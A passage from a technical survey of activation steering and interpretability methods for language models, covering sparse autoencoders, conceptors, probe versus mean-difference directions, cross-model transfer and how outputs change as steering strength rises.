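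4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the predicted answers more probable, with the model's weights fixed.
5. Count how often the swap gives the predicted answer on new pairs.

Along the single direction (0.6, 0.8), a base state of (3, 2) has coordinate 3.4 and a source state of (1, 6) has coordinate 5.4. Replacing the base state's coordinate with the source state's adds 2 along the direction and gives (4.2, 3.6).

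To separate two concepts, the researcher can include pairs in which the swap should leave the answer unchanged, so that training penalises cross-effects directly. None of the other methods optimises the entries of the cross-effect table this way. The search assumes that the researcher has guessed a variable the model computes and has chosen the right layer and number of dimensions. Because the search optimises the output, it may also find a subspace that changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use, though researchers dispute this.

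### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled concepts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of directions, usually many more than the hidden state has numbers, while using only a few at a time. A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and trains both parts to minimise

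$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k.$$

The second term penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Adding the matching column of $W_d$ to a hidden state steers the model toward that feature.

Politeness and formality can get separate features even if they often occur together, provided that enough texts contain one without the other. The method assumes that each hidden state is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. When this assumption fails, the network may split one concept over several features, merge two concepts that nearly always occur together, or lose information when it rebuilds the hidden state. The columns of $W_d$ also need not be perpendicular, so steering with one feature can change another, as in the example with a cosine of 0.6.

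The evidence is mixed on whether these features are better than simple directions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) reports that features learned without labels align with the directions of the words that name a class. It also cites an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing.

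### Conceptors

A conceptor describes a concept by the whole cloud of hidden states that its texts produce. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, picture it as an ellipsoid around the cloud, long where the hidden states spread widely and short where they hardly vary. Herbert Jaeger had originally devised conceptors for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The conceptor is the matrix

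$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^{\top},$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the hidden states, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $a$ is a setting called the aperture. (This $R$ is unrelated to the one in distributed alignment search.) Along each principal direction of the cloud, multiplying by $C$ keeps the share $\sigma/(\sigma + a^{-2})$ of a hidden state, where $\sigma$ is the average squared size of the cloud in that direction. At an aperture of 10, a direction with $\sigma = 1$ keeps 99%, one with $\sigma = 0.01$ keeps 50%, and one with $\sigma = 0.001$ keeps 9%.

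Conceptors can be combined like logical statements. NOT $C$ is $I - C$, which suppresses what $C$ keeps. AND keeps the directions that two conceptors share:

$$C_A \wedge C_B = (C_A^{-1} + C_B^{-1} - I)^{-1}.$$

"Formality and not politeness" is then a matrix that a researcher can calculate without going back to the texts.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression in three models, using 100 pairs of contrasting sentences per concept. Each conceptor pooled activations from both sides of the contrast, such as positive and negative sentences for sentiment. In the Gemma models, the ten main directions of the pooled sentiment activations contained at least 95% of the squared length of the difference-of-means vector. The ten main directions from the positive or negative sentences alone contained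 about 10%. The pattern was weaker in Qwen2.5-3B and for political leaning.

The paper infers that a conceptor can achieve any effect that an additive steering vector can, but the geometry doesn't establish this. Multiplying by $C$ shrinks a hidden state by different amounts in different directions and can't push it further along any of them. A cloud of hidden states that pools the positive and negative sides of a concept also doesn't favour positive over negative. Conceptors may still damage the text less in practice, since the paper reports degenerate text in 13% of outputs steered with them, against 58% for additive methods.

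Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also measured how much the clouds of different concepts overlap, using the average squared cosine between their ten main directions. The overlap was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 for political leaning and depression, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. Two sets of ten directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions would overlap by only 0.005 by chance, though they call the measured values low. The value of 0.34 is close to the overlap of 0.36 in the worked example, where the directions have a cosine of 0.6, and it means that deleting sentiment's ten main directions would remove about a third of depression's.

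Part of this overlap may have little to do with the concepts. The formula for $R$ doesn't subtract the average hidden state, which is probably similar for all English sentences. If one of the ten directions is the same for every concept, it alone contributes 0.1 to the overlap. More generally, a conceptor keeps whatever is large in the hidden states of its texts, which can include sentence length or topic.

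### Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other

Suppose a model stores one concept as $(x, 0)$ and another as $(0, x)$, where $x$ varies from text to text. The two vectors are always perpendicular, yet each determines the other. Covariance across texts detects this dependence. But if the second concept is stored as $(0, x^2)$ and the distribution of $x$ is symmetric around zero, the covariance is zero, and detecting the dependence requires a nonlinear measure.

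Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, compared such measures as training penalties. They were fine-tuning language models to judge the quality of texts in many languages, a task in which models tend to favour machine-translated text over human writing. The design splits each text's representation into a part for judging quality and a part meant to absorb the bias, and a penalty discourages the two from overlapping. Bias severity is the share of consistent judgements that favour the machine-translated text, where "consistent" means that the verdict survives swapping the order of the two texts. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

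| Penalty | What it reduces | Bias severity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.284 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonality | Cosine between the two parts | 0.215 | 1.05 |
| Cross-covariance | Linear dependence across texts | 0.142 | 1.18 |
| Kernel measure (HSIC) | Linear and nonlinear dependence | 0.138 | 2.78 |

Making the two parts perpendicular gave about half the improvement of the cross-covariance penalty. The kernel measure added little, which suggests that most of the harmful dependence was linear in this case. The gap of 0.004 between the cross-covariance penalty and the kernel measure is too small to rank them without error estimates.

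Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell human from machine-translated text. With their full method, which uses the cross-covariance penalty, the probe scored 50.3% (chance) on the part of the representation for judging quality and 96.1% on the part for the bias. It scored 82.4% on the representation of an ordinarily fine-tuned judge. All of this work relies on training to separate the concepts. Making two steering vectors perpendicular in an already trained model changes only the vectors, so the dependence between the concepts in the model remains.

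In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a whole cross-effect table. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and prompted it after each sentence to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They then steered the model toward one emotion at a time and recorded the change in all six ratings. Steering toward sadness also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings.

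The cross-effects between emotions were related to how far apart the emotions were on a map that Bigelow and colleagues drew from the unsteered ratings. Distance on this map correlated with the size of the steering effects at 0.65, so it accounts for about 42% of their variation. Among story genres, the correlation was 0.42. Difference-of-means vectors moved the other concepts less than probe weights did, but their largest effect on the intended concept was also smaller.

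The researchers don't report making the vectors perpendicular first, so the study shows cross-effects but doesn't show that perpendicular vectors would still have them. The study also makes it less obvious that separation is always the right goal. Distances in the map had a correlation of 0.93 with distances in a map based on human ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are. If sadness and anger share unpleasantness, a sadness vector that leaves anger and happiness unchanged may no longer represent what people mean by sadness. Reporting the full row of the table avoids having to decide in advance whether the concepts should be separated.

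### How many dimensions does a concept need?

A single linear read-out needs only one direction, because its score $w^{\top}h$ depends only on the part of $h$ along $w$. Saurez and colleagues prove more generally that if a linear part of a language model, such as the final comparison with the token vectors, can decode a feature, that feature must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. Their theorem assumes linear decoding, so it doesn't establish that every concept has a direction. They also report a small model with a nonlinear output stage that learned a division task to about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20%.

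A concept can also have several read-outs, since different layers and tokens may use different aspects of it. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The number of directions needed also depends on the purpose. One good direction may be enough to push a model toward a concept, but erasing the concept means finding every direction that carries it.

Direct counts of a concept's dimensions are hard to interpret. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues add up the share that a conceptor keeps along each direction, and by this count sentiment takes up the fewest dimensions and depression the most. But the total depends on the aperture, can't exceed 200 (the number of sentences used), and includes all other variation in those sentences.

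In steering experiments, the number of directions needed to control a behaviour varies. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction is enough to control refusals triggered by safety training, but even five do not reliably control refusal in general contexts. Whether a model follows its context or its prior answer may depend on a one-dimensional subspace.

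Steering along several directions can improve performance on a task even if each concept has only one direction. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined steering vectors for five personality traits and searched for the best weights using a handful of examples per task. On a coding test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59 without steering, 61 and 67 with two standard kinds of single vector, and 72 with the combination. Some of the gain may come from tuning the weights to the task rather than from the extra directions.

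## Does the direction that detects a concept also change it?

LEACE measures a concept along one direction and subtracts it along another. These directions may also differ in steering, where researchers often train a probe and then add its weights to the hidden state as a steering vector. This works well only if the direction that best detects the concept is also a good direction for changing it.

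The two directions differ in the two-number example used for LEACE. Suppose the first number rises with how positive a review is and with its length, while the second rises only with length. Among reviews of the same sentiment, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. As before, the mean difference is (1, 0) and the best linear detector has weights (1, −0.8). But adding (1, −0.8) to a hidden state also lowers the second number, as if the review had become shorter.

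### From the best detector to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions that runs from a detector to the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse discounts directions in which examples of one class vary widely, and $\lambda$ limits the discount. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives Fisher's linear discriminant, the best possible detector when both classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference. In the example:

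| $\lambda$ | Direction before rescaling | AUC as a probe | Change in the first number per push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

If the later layers use only the first number to judge sentiment, the best detector is the weakest steering direction in the table.

Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain recordings in 2014. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern is how the measurements change when the signal changes. A filter can give a large weight to a sensor that carries none of the signal, because that sensor helps cancel noise. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the measurements gives the pattern. In the example, multiplying the filter (1, −0.8) by the covariance within each class gives (0.36,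 0), which points along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker show that the pattern of Fisher's discriminant is always the mean difference.

This algebra describes how the hidden states vary across texts. It doesn't include the later layers, which determine how changing those states affects the output, so only an experiment can show which direction steers best.

### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

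Sadeghi and Becker tested the family on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used TruthfulQA (817 questions with true and false answers) for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They estimated the directions on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

To steer, they replaced the hidden state $h$ with $h + a\lVert h\rVert w_\lambda$, so the strength $a$ is a fraction of the hidden state's length. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering changed the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false answer. For sentiment, they added "Overall, the experience was" to the opening of a review and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

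A direction can appear to steer well only because it disturbs the model more. The researchers therefore compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences as

$$K = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} p_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_T(y \mid x)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, $p_0$, and with steering, $p_T$. It is zero when steering doesn't change these probabilities. For small pushes, $K$ grows with the square of the strength, while the steering effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Suppose direction A has an effect of 0.40 at $K = 0.004$ and direction B has an effect of 0.25 at $K = 0.001$. Halving the push along A reduces its side effect, $K$, to 0.001 and its steering effect to about 0.20, so B is the better direction because it has a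 larger effect at the same $K$.

The fixed value was the side effect of the mean difference at $a = 0.1$. For Gemma, it was the side effect at $a = 0.01$, where a strength of 0.1 had a side effect about 100 times larger. So strengths aren't comparable between models, even when expressed as a share of the hidden state's length.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where $\tau$ is the average variance per dimension within a class. The AUC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference. The ranges in the table include every direction within one standard error of the best. The last three columns give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect.

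| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Effect at $\lambda = \tau$ | Best intermediate direction | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
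| Sentiment, Llama | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the best detector was a poor steering direction. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered better than either. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness was nearly useless as a probe (AUC 0.60) but still steered the model.

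A simple model explains most of this. It assumes that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the behaviour, so the steering effect depends on the cosine between the push and the mean difference, and on how hard one can push before reaching the side-effect limit. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along the mean difference. The model's predictions correlated with the measured effects along the family at 0.91 to 1.00, but they were too low for sentiment and for Gemma.

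The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths per model with a coarser set of directions. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were nearer the mean difference than the best directions for probing. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer the model at all. In four of those 59, the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped. The 60 combinations come from three models and two concepts, so they aren't independent.

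The exact best direction was much less stable. In the main test, the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When the researchers used the same texts for both, the advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. (Gemma's figure of 1.87 for truthfulness arises mainly because the mean difference became much weaker.) For truthfulness in Llama, an intermediate direction had an advantage at layers 16 and 18 but not at layer 14. The evidence supports starting near the mean difference, but not any particular value of $\lambda$.

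### Carrying directions to another model

If detecting and changing are different operations, a direction should also transfer differently between models depending on its use. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps that predict one model's hidden states from another's on 12,800 neutral texts. A push in model A becomes a push in model B through the map from A to B. A probe needs the map in the other direction, because

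$$w_A^{\top}h_A \approx w_A^{\top}(M_{B\to A}h_B + c) = (M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A)^{\top}h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The probe in B is therefore $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$. Using the wrong rule can ruin the result. With the right rule, truthfulness probes transferred to Gemma had 88% to 89% of the above-chance AUC of Gemma's own probe, compared with 10% with the wrong rule. Gemma's mean-difference vector for truthfulness, transferred to Llama and Qwen with the rule for steering vectors, had 62% and 69% of the effect of those models' own vectors. When it was transferred with the rule for probes, its effect was slightly negative.

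With the right rules, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUC across twelve combinations of model pair and concept. Mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases. This comparison somewhat overstates the probes' advantage because an AUC near 1 hardly falls when the separation between classes shrinks. When the researchers converted the AUCs into estimates of that separation, assuming each class follows a bell curve, the probes kept 65% to 79% of it and did better than the mean differences in 9 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which could account for part of the loss in steering.

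### Steering toward "I don't know"

The researchers also steered the models toward abstaining on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. For each question they recorded one main answer and five random samples, and the models could answer "I don't know". If none of the six answers was correct, they called a wrong main answer uncertain when at most two samples repeated it and confident when at least four did. The steering vector was the mean difference between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was.

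| Increase in abstention, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Steering rarely corrected errors. When the main answer was wrong but a sample was right, steering corrected the main answer 3% to 11% of the time, about as often as steering along a random direction with the same side effect.

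The gap between uncertain and confident errors could come from a difference in bias strength, even if the models are equally susceptible on both kinds of question. An answer that barely leads "I don't know" needs only a small push to change. Random directions also turned more uncertain errors than confident ones into abstentions at every strength, which fits this explanation.

For this concept, the probe direction steered almost as well as the mean difference. On uncertain errors, it raised abstention by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 30 and 18 for the mean difference. Only Llama showed a clear gap, with a rise of 32 points for the probe direction and 44 for the mean difference. The model already abstained on most of the questions with no correct answer, so the vector mainly separates questions the model declines from questions it gets right.

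A probe can also be used to select which questions to steer, with the mean difference as the steering direction. In Llama, steering only the questions that the probe flagged reduced the loss of correct answers from 7 to 2 percentage points and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. In all three models, steering every question more weakly produced a smaller gain for the same loss of correct answers.

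### Noise in the probe weights

A probe's weights can also point in a useless direction because of noise. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed ridge regression, which predicts a number from the hidden state and penalises large weights. They split the hidden states into perpendicular directions that don't correlate with one another. The weight on each is then

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

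where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $n$ is the number of examples. A direction unrelated to the target still has some covariance with it by chance, typically $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Without the penalty, its weight is therefore about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and a target of standard deviation 1, an irrelevant direction with $\sigma = 10$ gets a weight of about 0.001, and one with $\sigma = 0.1$ gets about 0.11. Ordinary regression can thus put much of its weight where the hidden states hardly vary.

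The researchers trained such probes to predict people's birth years from Llama 2 7B's hidden states. They then gave the model a prompt such as "{name} was born in 19", replaced the hidden state's coordinate along the probe direction with another person's, and compared the predicted decade with that other person's birth decade. The unpenalised probe explained 93% of the variance in birth year, but swapping along its direction left the average squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe explained only 75% of the variance but reduced the error to 7.1. Distributed alignment search, which chooses a direction by its effect on the output, reduced it to 6.4, which still left predictions typically off by about two and a half decades.

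The 93% is inflated because the researchers tested the probe on its training examples. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 people, ordinary regression would explain about half the variance even in random numbers. People's hidden states also differ very little along the unpenalised direction, so the swap changed them only slightly. The experiment didn't equalise side effects either. However, the same problem occurred in a small artificial network for which the researchers could list every possible input of up to eight tokens, so sampling noise isn't the only cause.

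### A readable count that doesn't move the answer

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked six open-weight models how many identical items a sequence contained. Ridge probes at the last prompt token explained 94% to 99.9% of the variance in held-out counts at every layer tested.

The researchers then set the hidden state's coordinate along the count direction to the value for a different number. The models' answers almost always stayed the same, although some edits were large. In one model, a change of 20 counts moved the hidden state by 57% of the distance between the model's actual states for the two counts. When the researchers copied the entire last-layer state from a prompt with a different count, each model produced the first token of that prompt's answer in all 20 trials. Copying only the coordinate that the probe reads never had this effect.

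The count direction at the last token therefore detects the count well but is useless for controlling the answer, though this doesn't show that the models ignore the count. Dai and Fan also shifted a larger subspace at the positions of the items themselves, in the middle layers. This moved the answer in the intended direction in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each count they shifted it by. The same edit at the last token had little or no effect. By the last layer, the part of the hidden state that determined the answer lay mostly along the vectors of the number tokens, as expected from how a model computes its logits. A null result from steering at one layer and token is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the model.

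### The causal inner product

Despite these differences, in one theory the directions that detect and change a concept are two forms of the same representation. Park, Choe and Veitch developed this theory for the final hidden state, which a model compares with a fixed vector for each token. For the concept "male or female", the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" detects the concept, because its dot product with the hidden state gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king".

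Adding this difference to the hidden state may also change other concepts, as in the earlier example with the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If $\gamma_W$ and $\gamma_Z$ are the token differences for two concepts, the causal inner product replaces the usual product $\gamma_W^{\top}\gamma_Z$ with $\gamma_W^{\top}M\gamma_Z$, where the matrix $M$ is chosen so that the new product is zero for concepts that can vary independently. The steering direction for the first concept is then $M\gamma_W$. In the example, it points along (0.8, −0.6), the same direction we got by subtracting the overlap.

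The theory is therefore compatible with the result that the best probe and the best steering vector differ in ordinary coordinates. In the theory, a matrix converts one into the other, much as the covariance of the hidden states converts a filter into a pattern.

Finding the right $M$ is difficult because output probabilities alone don't determine it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* notes that changing the coordinates of the hidden states, with a compensating change to the token vectors, leaves every output probability the same. For example, doubling the first number in every hidden state and halving it in every token vector preserves all logits but changes the cosine between the hidden-state directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from 0.60 to 0.83. The choice of $M$ therefore depends on assumptions about which concepts vary independently. *Toward a Flexible Framework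 for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that the original method works only for two-valued concepts that single-token pairs can express, such as "male" and "female". Most steering takes place in earlier layers and concerns broader behaviour.

### Effects through an unused pathway

A successful intervention can also give a misleading picture of how the model works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping part of a hidden state can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

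Suppose a layer produces two numbers. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is the same for both prompts. Let the two states be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and swap their coordinates along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The second state becomes

$$(-1, 0) + 1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).$$

The second number has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes and the diagonal appears to carry the concept. But replacing the whole state with (1, 0) would not have changed the output. The swap combined a difference that does not affect the output with a control that was inactive.

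Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes very little to the task. They expect such directions to be common in the hidden units of feed-forward layers and less common in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. In the residual stream, they found a direction for the same information that further tests supported.

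In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion would also reject explanations that seem correct, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the search. The dispute is partly about what counts as "used". Makelov and colleagues acknowledge an equivalent description in which the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the concept, but whose effects normally cancel out. The swap changes only one of them, so their effects no longer cancel out.

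Steering through a pathway the model doesn't normally use may be harmless, since the vector still changes the output and the measured susceptibility is real. It becomes a problem when a researcher treats that effect as evidence of how the model normally represents the concept, or of how far it leaned toward the concept beforehand. Swapping the whole state is a useful check, because if swapping one part has a much larger effect, that swap probably disturbs a balance between parts of the state.

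### From probe weights to a steering strength

Some steering methods push along a probe's direction and calculate the strength for each token by a formula. The shortest push that raises the score $w^{\top}h + c$ by an amount $t$ is $t\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$. But the score itself depends partly on the penalty used in training, and the same rise in score can have very different effects. In the review example, with weights (1, −0.8), each of these pushes raises the score by 1:

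| Push | Change in the number for sentiment | Change in the number for length |
|---|---|---|
| (0.61, −0.49), along the probe | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| (1, 0), along the mean difference | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −1.25), along length only | 0 | −1.25 |

A researcher who checks the steered state with the same probe would judge all three equally successful, although the last one doesn't change sentiment at all.

Researchers therefore have to estimate steering strength from the model's output. They can start with the mean difference and a few ridge directions, measure the change in log-odds at several strengths, and compare the directions at strengths that produce equal side effects. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by the intervention's effect rather than the probe's accuracy. The prompts used for this choice need to be separate from those used to measure the final effect, because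 the selected direction's effect will look too large on the prompts used to select it.

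## What happens to the output as steering strength rises?

To choose a steering strength based on the model's output, a researcher needs to know how the output changes across the whole range of strengths. The straight line $m(\alpha) = b + s\alpha$ describes the response only at low strengths. At higher strengths, the response is no longer linear, the text deteriorates, and some words that steering first made more likely become less likely again.

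### A response curve for each token

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the curve exactly for a simplified language model. Every token belongs to one concept, and each context contains tokens of a single concept. A token is more probable after a context of its own concept than after any other. The model has no layers. It stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by the token vectors to get the logits. It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

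Suppose the steering vector is the mean difference between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. The logits are linear in the hidden state, so adding $\alpha$ times this vector adds $\alpha$ times the difference in average logits. After perfect training, the logits equal log-probabilities up to a constant that softmax removes. Steering therefore raises the logit of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, where

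$$M(z) = \operatorname{average}_{\text{with}} \log p(z \mid c) - \operatorname{average}_{\text{without}} \log p(z \mid c).$$

A token with a typical probability of 7.4% in joyful contexts and 1% in others has $M = \log 7.4 \approx 2$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call $M$ the token's log-odds. $M$ compares one token across two sets of contexts, whereas the propensity compares two answers in one context.

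If $p(z)$ is the token's probability without steering, its probability at strength $\alpha$ is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

To see how this changes with $\alpha$, take the logarithm. The numerator contributes $\log p(z) + \alpha M(z)$, which grows at the rate $M(z)$. The logarithm of the denominator grows at the rate $\bar M_\alpha$, the average of $M$ over all tokens weighted by their current probabilities. Hence

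$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\left(M(z) - \bar M_\alpha\right).$$

A token gains probability only while its $M$ exceeds the current average. That average also moves:

$$\frac{d\bar M_\alpha}{d\alpha} = \sum_z M(z)\,p_\alpha(z)\left(M(z)-\bar M_\alpha\right) = \mathrm{Var}_\alpha(M).$$

A variance is never negative, so the average keeps rising as long as the tokens differ in $M$, and it overtakes one token after another. Here is an invented vocabulary of three tokens:

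| Strength | "ecstatic", $M=2$ | "happy", $M=1$ | "table", $M=0$ | Average of $M$ | Variance of $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.59 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.16 |

The probability of "happy" rises until the average of $M$ reaches 1, at a strength of about 0.9, and then falls. At zero strength, "ecstatic" and "happy" have the same susceptibility, 15 percentage points per unit of strength. At a strength of 2, "ecstatic" gains 27 points per unit and "happy" loses 16. We therefore can't predict from susceptibility near zero which token will be most probable under stronger steering.

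In the simplified model, each token's probability generally rises to a single peak and then falls as steering strength increases. The exceptions are tokens with the highest $M$, whose probability always rises, and tokens with the lowest $M$, whose probability always falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than any token inside it.

### From tokens to concepts

If "ecstatic" and "happy" both belong to the concept of joy, its total probability in the example rises from 40% to 72%, 93% and 99%, even though "happy" declines for most of the way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept always rises with strength in their model. The log-odds of a concept against all other tokens have the slope

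$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{F_\alpha}{1-F_\alpha} = \bar M_{\text{inside}} - \bar M_{\text{outside}},$$

where $F_\alpha$ is the concept's probability and the two averages cover the tokens inside and outside the concept. This gives a roughly S-shaped curve for the probability.

The log-odds between two single tokens still follow the straight line for the propensity. For example, the log-odds of "ecstatic" over "happy" rise by exactly 1 per unit of strength. The slope for joy against everything else increases from 1.25 at zero strength to 1.71 at a strength of 2, because "ecstatic" makes up a growing share of the concept. So two researchers can measure different susceptibilities for the same model and vector if one compares two words and the other compares whole concepts.

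A concept whose tokens all have a lower $M$ than the rest of the vocabulary always declines. If a non-target concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest values of $M$, its probability goes to zero under strong steering in either direction. (The paper's prose describes such concepts as returning to their unsteered probability, but its formula and proof give zero.)

### The cost to everything else

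Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the general cost of steering by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next in a text. For small strengths, the increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\operatorname{average}_{c}\left[\mathrm{Var}_c(M)\right],$$

where the average runs over contexts. In the three-token example this gives 0.225 at a strength of 1 and 0.90 at a strength of 2, close to the exact values of 0.27 and 1.11. The same variance drives the average of $M$ upward, so a vector that separates tokens more sharply also costs more at a given strength.

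The formula has no term proportional to $\alpha$ because the perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its cross-entropy, so any steering makes it worse. The proof doesn't cover a real model that fits the test text imperfectly, and a little steering could improve such a model slightly.

Very strong steering works differently in a real transformer, the layered network behind current language models, because it normalises hidden states. Later layers read a normalised state, so what they add stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. The term $\alpha v$ then dominates the sum, and the final normalisation removes its length. The logits approach

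$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(v),$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the final normalisation and the rows of $W$ are the token vectors. The prompt has disappeared from this expression, so if the researcher steers every position, all prompts end up with the same next-token probabilities. Cross-entropy then levels off. In the simplified model, which doesn't normalise, it would keep growing.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, mostly with vectors built from 500 texts that showed the concept and 500 that did not.

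The cross-entropy results agree best with the theory. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose on both sides of zero strength and levelled off at large strengths in every model.

Individual tokens also behaved broadly as predicted. Among the most probable tokens at a strength of 200, the majority had peaked at lower strengths and a few were still rising. Many were obviously related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. But when the researchers steered at intermediate layers, the tokens that came to dominate were generally not the ones with the most extreme $M$. The two matched only at the final layer, where the simplified model is closest to the real one. The theory therefore explains the shape of the curves at intermediate layers but can't predict which tokens will dominate.

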